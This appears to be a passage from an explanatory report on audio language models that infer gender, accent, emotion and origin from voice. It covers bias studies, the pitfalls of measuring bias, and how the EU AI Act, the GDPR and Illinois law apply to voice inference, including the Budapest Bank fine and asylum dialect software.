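For the two groups to receive the same mix of offers, 20 of every 100 answers to one group would have to change.

With more than two groups, researchers need a single score. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE*, measure each group's distance from the average distribution, take the mean of those distances, and divide by the largest value it could have. If there are *G* groups and *D* is the mean distance, the score is

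100 × *D* / (1 − 1/*G*)

Here each group is 10 points from the average, so *D* is 0.1 and the score is 100 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 20, the same as before.

Chance can produce a score above zero even without bias. If the assistant treated both groups identically, with offers in the proportions 60, 20 and 20, a test with 100 independent calls per group would still produce an average score of about 7. Lin's team therefore shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled data gave a score at least as large as the real one. All answers to one speaker's voice have to stay in the same group during the shuffle, because they are not independent observations.

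### Less helpful answers for some accents

Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice Behind the Words*, tested whether accent and gender affect the quality of advice. They wrote 40 questions on matters such as negotiating a raise or reporting a safety problem, and made a second version of each with hesitations. A voice-cloning system then read both versions in six English accents, with one male and one female voice for each accent. Each of three models answered all 960 recordings, giving 2,880 answers.

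A language model rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, seeing only the text of the question and the answer. Answers to the Eastern European woman's voice averaged 3.15, the lowest of the 12 voices, and 41.7% of them were rated 1 or 2. Answers to the Southern British woman's voice averaged 3.62, the highest, and 25.0% of them were rated 1 or 2. The low-rated answers were mostly generic and about half as long as the good ones, but they weren't rude.

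Accent had no statistically significant effect across all the ratings (*p* = 0.33). When the judge instead chose between two answers, a more sensitive comparison, it preferred the answer to the Eastern European accent in 142 cases and the answer to the other accent in 192, a significant difference. Eighteen people then chose the best and worst of four answers in 420 trials, without knowing which voice had asked the question. They ranked answers to the Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly below answers to the American accent, and ranked answers to the Indian accent highest.

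The human check supports a difference in answer quality between the accents tested. It gives no separate figures for men and women, so it doesn't confirm the gap between 3.15 and 3.62. The study also used only one voice for each combination of accent and gender, so its results may reflect the individual speakers rather than their accents, and another Eastern European woman might have received better advice.

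*From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the same models and questions, separates failed interactions, such as an off-topic or very short reply, from coherent replies with biased content. Instead of a judge, it used the number of words in each reply and the reply's similarity in meaning to the question. With LFM2-Audio, replies to the Eastern European woman's voice were 18 words shorter on average than replies to the man's, but closer in meaning to the question (0.77 against 0.65). The share of low-quality replies ranged from 15% to 33% across voices, but those differences weren't statistically significant.

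A user sees only the reply to her own voice, so she can't tell whether someone else would have received a better one. In the same study, 24 people used voice conversion to speak to a system in another voice, while 19 others observed recorded conversations. When the researchers had judged a reply harmless, people using a converted voice rated it more acceptable than observers did (3.73 against 3.27 out of 5) and trusted it more. For replies the researchers considered concerning, the two groups did not differ significantly overall. In a housing inquiry, however, people using a converted voice rated such a reply 1.17 for acceptability, while observers rated it 3.44. That comparison was exploratory and involved few people.

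### Stereotypes about the speaker

Lin's team gave twelve models open-ended tasks with recordings of real people. The gender test used recordings of 91 actors reading the same 12 sentences. The accent test used recordings of 406 second-language speakers of English, with six first languages among them, reading the same paragraph. The models wrote a story, suggested hobbies, reviewed a job candidate, cast an actor and profiled a luxury shopper. A language model extracted details such as occupation from each answer, and a human annotator agreed with 97.2% of 2,280 extracted details.

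All 12 models showed statistically significant differences in at least four of the ten combinations of task and trait. In its stories, DeSTA more often made characters nurses, waitresses and librarians when the speaker was a woman, and mechanics and jazz musicians when the speaker was a man. DeSTA also had the highest score in the study, 45.87 for gender on hobbies. With two groups, that score means the distributions overlap by about 54%, although according to the paper they barely overlap at this level.

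The results depended heavily on the task. For gender, the average score was 14.02 on hobbies and 1.93 on the job review. Lin and colleagues point out that most models rated everyone moderately competent and worth average pay, whoever was speaking, so the low score does not show that the models reviewed candidates fairly. The high score is also hard to interpret, because the hobby instruction asks for suggestions based on the "implicit context" of the audio, which a model could take as a request to personalize. The story instruction requires a gender, race and age for the main character, so a model may copy the speaker's gender and then apply a stereotype it learned from text.

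Choi, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *VoiceBBQ*, used multiple-choice questions instead. They converted 58,492 passages from BBQ, a written test of social bias, into speech using 16 synthetic voices, four for each combination of gender and American or British accent. When a passage leaves out the information needed to answer a question, the right answer is "unknown", but a biased model picks the person who fits a stereotype. Switching between male and female voices changed LLaMA-Omni's bias score by up to 7.3 percentage points. For Qwen2-Audio, most changes were below one point, though the largest was 3.3.

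The researchers expected Qwen2-Audio's answers to be more sensitive to the voice than LLaMA-Omni's, because Qwen2-Audio's encoder was trained further with the rest of the model, whereas LLaMA-Omni uses a frozen copy of Whisper's encoder. They found the opposite and suggested that the extra training had reduced this sensitivity, but comparing two models that differ in many ways can't confirm this.

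Other tests rank the same two models differently. In *VIBE*, Qwen2-Audio had the highest gender score of the 12 models on stories, at 37.96. Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, found no significant gender stereotyping in LLaMA-Omni. They gave eight models 1,370 recordings in which men and women spoke the same words, and asked which of two terms, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant", better described the speaker. One likely reason for the disagreement is that the voice in *VoiceBBQ* reads a passage about other people, while the other tests are about the speaker. A model's result on one kind of test is therefore poor evidence of its result on the other.

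Holtermann's team measured stereotyping with a log odds ratio, which is 0 if the model chooses the stereotypically male term equally often for both sexes and positive if its choices follow the stereotype. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest value, 0.63 for professions, so its odds of choosing the male term were about 1.9 times as high for a man's voice as for a woman's. The value was only 0.23 when the team replaced the voices with written text and a typically male or female name.

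### What can pass for bias

A model that mishears an accent may give worse answers without associating the accent with anything. Shamsaie and Modarressi asked spoken comprehension questions in four accents:

| Accent | gpt-realtime-2, correct | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, correct |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |

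Errors were nearly twice as common for the Mandarin accent as for the American one. These errors harm the people affected, but recognizing speech in that accent more accurately would reduce them, whereas correcting a stereotype would require changing how the model uses the accent. Testers can distinguish mishearing from stereotyping by having the model transcribe the same recordings. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni transcribed every accent with a word error rate between 5.8% and 9.1%, so mishearing is unlikely to explain differences in their answers.

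The check failed for LFM2-Audio, which sometimes answered the question instead of transcribing it and had an error rate of 57.4% for the Eastern European accent. It also had the largest difference in helpfulness between accents, 0.59 points. The difference is weak evidence of a stereotype because mishearing may explain some of it. But mishearing may not explain all of it, since the model's transcription was even worse for the Indian accent.

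Synthetic voices can also confound a test. A synthesizer may produce a clear American accent and a slightly garbled Mandarin one, in which case the model would be responding to the garbling. Shamsaie and Modarressi generated all their voices with Google's software. They correctly argue that because OpenAI's system also shows a gap, a quirk shared by Google's synthesizer and Google's model can't be the only cause, but a badly rendered accent could affect both systems. Their better evidence comes from real conversations, where the gaps between groups in open models followed a similar pattern (a rank correlation of 0.86). Speakers from different countries may also differ in age or in the microphones they use, so agreement between the synthetic and real tests is more convincing than either alone.

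A judge model can also distort the result. If it sees only text, it can't be prejudiced against a voice, but it may prefer longer answers or miss differences that matter to people. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, the judge and human raters both assessed 44 groups of answers. They agreed on the worst answer 61.4% of the time and on the best 52.3%, compared with 25% by chance. In one comparison, the human ratings differed significantly between accents, but the judge's did not. Testers who rely on a judge alone may therefore underestimate unequal treatment.

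### Whether a fair model must ignore the voice

In *Acoustic-Based Gender Differentiation in Speech-Aware Language Models*, Choi, Seol and colleagues (2025) argue that a fair model should give everyone the same answer to some questions but not to others, whereas the same-words test assumes that it always should. They recorded 1,151 questions in each of eight synthetic voices, making 9,208 recordings. Of these questions, 402 had nothing to do with gender, such as which of two restaurants to choose, and 449 offered a stereotypically male and a stereotypically female answer. The other 300, on topics such as biology, titles or the rules of sport, had answers that depend on gender.

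Six versions of LLaMA-Omni gave nearly the same answers to men's and women's voices in all three groups. On the stereotype questions, five of the six significantly favored the male option whoever was speaking. These models would do well on a same-words test while giving women answers designed for men, so testers need to check which answer everyone gets as well as whether it varies. But when the researchers added a "cannot be determined" option, only two models still significantly favored the male answer, and one favored the female answer.

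The researchers count it as a failure when a model doesn't vary its answers to gender-dependent questions. One of their examples is "What are my sex chromosomes?", but a voice doesn't reveal a person's chromosomes. A model that guessed from the voice would be wrong for many transgender people, and could be wrong for anyone with an unusually high or low voice. The largest model chose "cannot be determined" for 63% of these questions, which is the better answer for many of them. An assistant that needs to know a user's sex can ask, or explain both cases.

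Inferring a trait from the voice is easier to justify when asking the user wouldn't help. Yang and colleagues trained assistants to respond more cautiously to children, who may not mention their age or realize that it matters. It is also easier to justify when a user asks for a recommendation based on how she sounds. In other cases, people have reason to object. In a survey of 1,000 Americans by Holtermann and colleagues, 43.6% said they would avoid a voice system that inferred traits such as gender or ethnicity to shape its answers. Among people who had never used a chatbot, 42.8% were strongly concerned, compared with 8.3% of daily users.

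In the survey team's tests, models that were better at identifying gender also showed more stereotyping, but they tended to be larger and may differ in other ways. Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher (2026) tested the link directly in *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods* by using adversarial training to remove gender information from three models' audio encoders. They then trained a second version that was meant to recognize gender but answer like the first version unless someone asked about it. The table gives each version's accuracy when asked the speaker's gender, followed by its log odds ratio for stereotyped word choices.

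| Model | Original | Gender removed | Gender kept, answers matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 81.5%, 0.40 | 46.0%, 0.10 | 70.4%, 0.23 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 99.9%, 0.24 | 54.5%, 0.10 | 99.9%, 0.22 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni | 96.4%, 0.25 | 50.8%, 0.18 | 93.4%, 0.21 |

Removing gender information reduced stereotyping in every model. Scores on a general test of audio understanding fell by less than four points for two models and rose for the third. But the removal was less complete than it appears from the accuracy figures. Nemotron declined to answer 37.1% of the gender questions and got 80.8% of the rest right, so it still detected gender in many voices. Qwen3-Omni answered "female" for 95.5% of the recordings.

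After the removal, Qwen2-Audio and Nemotron also used the wrong pronoun more often when describing speakers, while Qwen3-Omni more often avoided pronouns. A developer who removes gender therefore also needs to stop the model from guessing it. The second version kept most of the ability to recognize gender but reduced stereotyping only slightly in the two newer models, so training a model to recognize a trait without acting on it remains difficult.

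For speaker verification, removing information about sex makes less sense, because it helps distinguish one person from another. *Fair-Gate* warns that forcing a model to ignore sex can discard useful information and reduce accuracy. Shamsaie and Modarressi instead trained a small addition to WavLM that keeps information about words, voice and style but pushes each into its own direction. They used equal numbers of recordings from every voice. On real accented speech, the word error rate fell from 16.1% to 14.9% for the best-served accent and from 28.7% to 23.5% for the worst-served. The gap between them narrowed from 12.6 to 8.6 points, and no accent group did worse than before.

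## Deciding whether the law allows an inference from voice

Before a shop analyses its refund calls, it has to find out whether the law allows it. That depends more on what the software infers than on the recording itself. In the European Union, the rules on biometrics don't apply if the software only transcribes the caller's words. If it also estimates how angry she is, the shop must tell her. Estimating how angry the clerk is breaks the law, except in a few medical and safety cases.

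A deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system in its work) or an auditor should establish, in order, whether the voice is used to identify someone, which trait the software infers, in what setting, with what notice or consent, and with what effect on the person.

Three laws matter most here. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and classes others as "high-risk", requiring documentation, checks on training data and human oversight. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any handling of information about identifiable people in the EU, including recordings of their calls. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act covers voiceprints, which are measurements of a voice that can identify the speaker.

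The EU's AI Act takes effect in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law passed in July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but not its existing bans or its duty to give notice.

| Date | What applies to inference from voice |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on inferring emotion at work and in education, and on sorting people biometrically by race, beliefs or sexual orientation |
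| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as emotion recognition and the examination of asylum claims |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities were already using |

Under the amended Act, the rules for high-risk systems apply to one sold before 2 December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. A call centre could therefore install emotion-recognition software before that date and use it for years without having to meet those rules.

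The European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines in February 2025 that explain the Act's bans. They are non-binding, according to the *Prohibited practices* page of the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Commission released draft guidelines on high-risk uses in May 2026 and finalized its guidelines on notices in July.

### Recognizing the speaker

Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR counts measurements as biometric data only if they allow or confirm someone's unique identification, and its stricter rules for sensitive data apply when identification is the purpose. A recording of the refund call is personal data, but containing a voice doesn't make it sensitive. The stricter rules apply when the shop computes a speaker embedding from the recording to check who is calling.

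The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that the AI Act's definition of biometric data does not require the data to identify the speaker. A system that measures a voice to estimate mood or age is using biometric data even if nobody could name the speaker from the result, so the Act covers many inferences that the GDPR's biometric rules leave out.

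When the aim is identification, the AI Act distinguishes between people who take part and people who don't. In the European Commission's online examples, a bank that confirms a customer's identity when she phones about her account is verifying her, which is not high-risk. Software that searches a database of voiceprints for a speaker who isn't actively involved is high-risk. A shop that secretly compared every caller with the voices of people who often ask for refunds would be much closer to the second example. If its database were large, the search would also return many wrong names.

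Illinois requires a company to get informed written consent before it collects a voiceprint. People can sue directly for damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Under a 2024 amendment, each person can recover only once for repeated collection by the same company in the same way. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* reports hundreds of suits under this law each year, many of them about face recognition.

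A speaker embedding that a company stores to recognize customers is easy to classify as a voiceprint, because its function is to recognize voices. The internal vectors of audio language models are harder to classify, because a probe can identify speakers from them even though they weren't designed for that. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* considers it unsettled whether they count as voiceprints. It is also unclear whether training a model on recordings counts as collecting biometric data. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), a face-recognition case, Facebook won after the court stressed that the law should not impose "extraordinary burdens on businesses", such as getting consent from everyone who appears in an uploaded photo. Developers of voice models could make the same argument.

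A suit against McDonald's involved a system closer to an ordinary voice assistant. A customer claimed that the company's automated drive-through had collected his voiceprint while taking his order, and in 2022 a federal judge in Illinois let the claim go ahead. The judge decided only that the allegation was plausible, but the case shows that a company can face a suit over a system whose main purpose is to understand orders.

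California's privacy law is broader in one respect, because it covers voice recordings from which someone could extract a voiceprint, even if the company never analyses them.

### The same call under different rules

The table applies these rules to one refund call in the EU. The last column covers only the GDPR's extra protection for sensitive data. The GDPR's ordinary rules apply to every row because the shop knows whose call it is.

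| What the software infers | AI Act | Sensitive data under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| The words | No biometric rule | Only if the words reveal something sensitive |
| Whether the caller matches the voice sample she registered | Not high-risk | Yes |
| Which of many stored voices matches hers, without her involvement | High-risk | Yes |
| Gender or age | Notice | No |
| Ethnic origin or health | High-risk, with notice | Yes |
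| Race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation | Banned | Yes |
| The caller's emotion | High-risk, with notice | Not by itself |
| The clerk's emotion | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Not by itself |

The ban on biometric sorting covers systems that use biometric data to infer people's race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. It does not cover ethnic origin or health, but the GDPR protects both as sensitive, so the draft guidelines treat sorting people by either one as high-risk. A developer could therefore be breaking the law by labelling voices by race, yet be free to sell a system that labels the same voices by ethnic origin if it meets the high-risk rules, even though both labels may rest on the same accent cues.

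A classifier can also infer a banned trait through a permitted one. When Marmor and colleagues predicted politicians' religion from their voices, the accuracy for Muslim speakers probably came from an Arabic accent. A company selling such a religion detector couldn't defend it by saying it measured only accent, because the system still infers religion. A system that named the accent and left the customer to draw conclusions would be harder to judge.

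The Act also distinguishes emotions from physical states such as pain and fatigue. The refund caller sounded more tired than angry, but a program would be recognizing emotion only if it labelled her "angry", not if it labelled her "tired". Calling the output an "angry attitude" makes no difference, because the draft guidelines count that as an emotion. Illness isn't an emotion either, but a system that sorted callers by signs of illness in their voices would be high-risk for a different reason, because it infers health.

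Software may also detect that a caller has raised her voice or is whispering without falling under the emotion rules, which apply once the system uses that observation to infer how she feels. The distinction is sensible in principle, since loudness is measurable and anger is an interpretation, but a call centre could display "raised voice" on a clerk's screen and let the clerk infer that the caller is angry.

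In its draft guidelines, the Commission expresses doubts about the technology, citing its limited reliability and large differences in how people express emotion across cultures and situations. Models trained on listeners' judgements can agree poorly with what speakers report feeling, which supports this concern. For customers, though, the Act deals with the problem through safeguards rather than a ban.

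### Why the words can escape

A program that infers emotion from typed text doesn't use biometric data. The draft guidelines give this as an example, and *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*, by the law firm CMS, lists written text among the cases the 2025 guidelines exclude from the workplace ban. An employer may therefore run sentiment analysis on an employee's emails without breaking the emotion ban, but not on her voice, even if both reveal that she is unhappy.

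The Act probably treats transcripts of speech the same way as emails if the emotion program receives only the text. This is an inference from the Act's definition, because the guidelines discuss text that someone has written. The inference would not cover a system in which a separate detector adds "caller is crying" to the transcript, because the detector would itself be inferring emotion from the voice or supplying an observation to a program that does.

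Because of text dominance, an audio language model can receive a whole recording, be asked for the speaker's emotion, and answer almost entirely from the words. A company might argue that such a system doesn't infer emotion from biometric data. An auditor could test that claim by playing the same sentence in different tones of voice. The defence would fail if the answers changed with the tone. Unchanged answers would support it, but they would also show that the company's emotion detector ignores the voice, which the company might not want to tell its customers.

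Inferences from a speaker's words are exempt only from the biometric rules. Under the GDPR, a named customer's transcript is still personal data, and a remark about her illness or her church is sensitive however the shop obtained it. Other parts of the AI Act also apply to text. For example, software that judges whether an asylum seeker's written story is plausible is high-risk even though it processes no speech.

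### At work and in education

Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) quotes the Act's ban on selling, installing or using AI to infer someone's emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions". The only exceptions are for medical or safety reasons.

The ban applies to employers as well as to the companies that sell them software. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that "workplace" includes virtual workplaces and covers the whole employment relationship, from recruitment to dismissal. A company that scored job applicants' enthusiasm from the sound of their recorded answers would therefore break the ban. So would a company that monitored emotional tone from voices in hybrid meetings, an example that Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited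 practices* (2025) takes from the Commission's guidelines.

The 2025 guidelines treat software that tracks call-centre employees' emotions as banned, but not software that tracks customers' emotions. Many phone systems record both speakers together, so a tool that gives the whole call an "anger" score may be scoring the employee too. A deployer that wants to analyse customers should separate the two voices before any audio reaches the emotion model, and should be able to show that the separation works.

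According to the law firm Wiggin, the Commission's guidelines allow some emotion recognition for training staff if the results don't reach the people who make personnel decisions. This exception isn't in the text of the ban, so it depends on the Commission's non-binding interpretation. It is also hard to enforce, because a manager who runs the training may later recommend promotions.

Many customer uses remain lawful. The Commission's examples include call-centre software that judges customers' satisfaction from tone, pitch and volume, or that uses anger to decide when to pass a caller to a human agent, and a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood. Both are high-risk, even though the watch shows the result only to its wearer. Callers can't easily avoid the software if the company handles complaints only by phone, although these uses look harmless compared with monitoring employees.

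### Notice, consent and the Budapest Bank case

Since August 2026, anyone who uses emotion recognition or biometric categorisation has had to tell the people exposed to it, unless the law permits the system for detecting or investigating crime. The European Commission (2026) explains in its final guidelines that this duty covers sorting by age or gender, even though neither is high-risk, and applies whether the system works live or on stored recordings. Deployers must give notice by the first exposure, in a form that children and people with disabilities can understand.

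For a phone line, that plausibly means a spoken message at the start of the call. An announcement that the company may record calls for training purposes wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't mention that software will estimate the caller's mood. The notice doesn't have to give the reason for the analysis, but data-protection law requires the company to explain that separately.

Besides notice, the GDPR requires a legal basis, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that the company has weighed against the interests of the people concerned. Sensitive data needs explicit consent or one of a few narrower grounds. A customer who has to phone for a refund has little real choice, so a shop shouldn't assume that staying on the line is consent.

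The Budapest Bank case involved only the GDPR. The facts come from *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a summary on the website of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators. The bank recorded every customer-service call. Each night, software searched the day's recordings for keywords and estimated each customer's emotional state. It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be angry or dissatisfied, and employees used the list to choose whom to call back. The system kept the results with the recording for 45 days.

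According to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine*, the bank used the results to monitor call quality, prevent complaints, and rate and improve the work of its staff. These were ordinary business purposes, but the bank never told customers about the analysis or gave them a way to object, and it knew about both failings when it planned the system. Its own assessment concluded that the processing posed a high risk to people's rights, yet the safeguards existed only on paper.

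The Hungarian data authority opened its investigation in 2021. In February 2022 it fined the bank 250 million forints (about €650,000). It ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions and to continue the processing only if it complied with the GDPR. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) reports that a court later upheld the decision.

The authority found breaches of the rules on lawful basis, purpose, transparency, the right to object and data protection by design. It did not cite Article 9, the GDPR's rule on sensitive data. That fits the distinction in the table, since the bank wasn't using voices to identify anyone and emotion isn't on the GDPR's list of sensitive data. An auditor can therefore use the case as evidence that a company can break the law by inferring emotion from voices even when no sensitive-data rule applies.

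In the summary, the decision also doesn't depend on how often the software was wrong. The authority warned that the results of AI processing are hard to confirm and may be biased, but even a perfectly accurate detector would have broken the same rules.

A bank that installed the same system today would also have to tell callers about the emotion recognition, and would have to meet the AI Act's high-risk rules if the product reached the market after 2 December 2027. The Act's ban would not apply to inferring customers' emotions. It is less clear whether the ban would cover ranking employees by how angry their customers sounded, because the software would infer the customer's emotion but the manager would use it to judge the employee. The Act has separate high-risk rules for systems that evaluate workers, so the bank could not assume that the customer exemption covers both uses.

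### Decisions about jobs

Discrimination law can also apply because of how software affects people, even if it was never meant to infer a trait. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over. An employer that screens applicants with a voice model may be liable if the model treats applicants' voices differently on any of these grounds.

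*The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* shows how this could happen. The researchers had 43 synthetic voices say "I consider myself a great construction worker" and asked GPT-4o whether to promote the speaker. It recommended promotion for 13 of the 20 male voices (65%) and 8 of the 23 female voices (34.8%). For a makeup sales job, the figures were 45% and 26%. The samples are small and some variations of the test showed little or no bias, so the results are weak evidence of how large the bias is. But the male and female voices said the same words, so an employer would find it hard to justify a difference of this kind in real hiring decisions.

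The company that sells the software may be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court accepted that a vendor whose tools recommend some candidates and reject others could count as the employer's agent. The case did not involve voice, but its reasoning would apply to voice interview software that ranks candidates.

To find unequal treatment, testers need to know which group each speaker belongs to, but ethnic origin and health are sensitive data under the GDPR. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act let developers and deployers of AI systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. Developers and deployers must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

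For speech, the first condition may be easier to meet than it looks. Synthetic voices can garble an accent, and anonymization changes the cues being tested, so a tester can reasonably argue that only recordings of real people will show how a system treats them. Cheaper synthetic tests should still come first.

### Dialect recognition in asylum cases

An inference from voice can affect a person much more than a lost refund would. In 2017, Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees introduced software that estimates where Arabic-speaking asylum seekers come from, using a short recording of their speech. Many applicants arrive without documents, and protection often depends on country of origin, so a Syrian and a Tunisian may have very different prospects.

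The office used the software because language experts are scarce and the software is quick. Officials described its output as one clue among several, with a caseworker making the decision. A result that supported an applicant's story could also help if the applicant had no other proof.

Critics replied that dialects don't stop at borders and that people who have lived in several countries change how they speak. They also feared that caseworkers would trust a percentage on a screen more than they should. *Vox-Profile* gives similar reasons for not inferring nationality from speech.

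Figures reported in 2018 put the software's error rate at between 15% and 20%. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many applicants are lying. Suppose 1,000 people say they are Syrian and 950 are telling the truth. If the software is wrong 15% of the time for both groups, it will contradict

950 × 0.15 ≈ 143 truthful applicants

and

50 × 0.85 ≈ 43 untruthful ones.

About 77% of the people whose stories the software flags would be telling the truth. A caseworker who knew only that the software was "85% accurate" would probably assume that most of them were lying. The calculation also assumes that errors are spread evenly, but they may fall mostly on people from border regions or minorities, whose speech is least like the reference recordings.

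The AI Act doesn't ban such systems. The Commission's online examples include a system that compares an applicant's voice with recordings from known places. It isn't classed as remote identification, because the applicant takes part and the aim isn't to establish who she is. But under the draft guidelines, software that suggests a country or region of origin from recorded speech is high-risk when officials use the result to examine an asylum claim. This applies even if a human makes the final decision, because the output can affect which statements the official believes or investigates further.

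The same interview falls under lighter rules if software only transcribes it. The draft guidelines treat transcription, translation and neutral summaries as preparatory tasks that can be exempt from the high-risk rules, as long as the software doesn't judge the applicant's credibility. That seems right, though a bad transcript can also damage an applicant's case. The exemption is safest when the office has measured transcription errors separately for each dialect.

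An authority that was using a dialect system before December 2027 has until 2 August 2030 to meet the high-risk rules. Until then, applicants have to rely on data-protection law, asylum procedure and the courts. An applicant's lawyer can still ask for the software's error rate for speakers from the region in question, which is more informative than the overall rate.

### Gender, age and other gaps

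The largest gap in the law is inferring gender from a voice for advertising. The draft guidelines give the example of a system that guesses customers' gender from their typing to personalise advertisements. They conclude that it isn't high-risk because gender is not sensitive data under the GDPR. The same reasoning would apply to a voice. A shop could sort callers into men and women and offer them different products if it gave notice and met the ordinary GDPR rules. Those rules include an absolute right to object to direct marketing, but a customer has to learn about the sorting before she can use that right.

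The law therefore restricts inferences about gender, the trait that models infer best, less than inferences about other traits. Even a highly accurate system can misgender a transgender customer, or correctly identify a customer as a woman and then show her stereotyped offers. Laws against sex discrimination may apply if the company offers men and women different prices or terms, but many advertisements would not do that.

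A wrong answer in an age check can shut an adult out of a service or let a child in. The draft guidelines nevertheless place age estimation for restricted services outside the high-risk category, so its developers don't have to meet the Act's accuracy requirements for high-risk systems. The guidelines' examples use faces and typing, but nothing in their reasoning excludes voices. The lack of accuracy requirements matters for voice because error rates in tests by Stewart and colleagues changed with the wording of the question and the treatment of refusals. A company that relies on voice for age checks should publish its rates for both kinds of error near the legal age limit, although the AI Act doesn't require this.

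Even the notice duty has a narrow exception. Sorting people biometrically doesn't count as categorisation if it is "ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons". A transcription program might qualify if it estimated a speaker's pitch range to recognize words better, but it would not qualify if it kept the estimate and sold it to advertisers, since transcription would work without the sale.

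General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. The Act defines emotion recognition by a system's purpose, but an audio language model can infer emotion whenever a user asks. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* notes that it may be unclear whether the model's developer or the company using the model has to prevent this. Under the draft guidelines, AI companions may count as emotion recognition systems if their makers intend them to infer feelings from voice or video calls. Advertising an assistant as sensitive to its user's mood is therefore strong evidence that it counts as one.

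The Act also doesn't stop companies from gathering voices in bulk. It bans the untargeted scraping of face images to build recognition databases, but Wiggin points out that the ban doesn't cover voice samples. The GDPR still applies to such a collection, and Illinois law also applies if the company extracts voiceprints from Illinois residents. Enforcing either law depends on someone finding out that a recording of their voice is in the collection.
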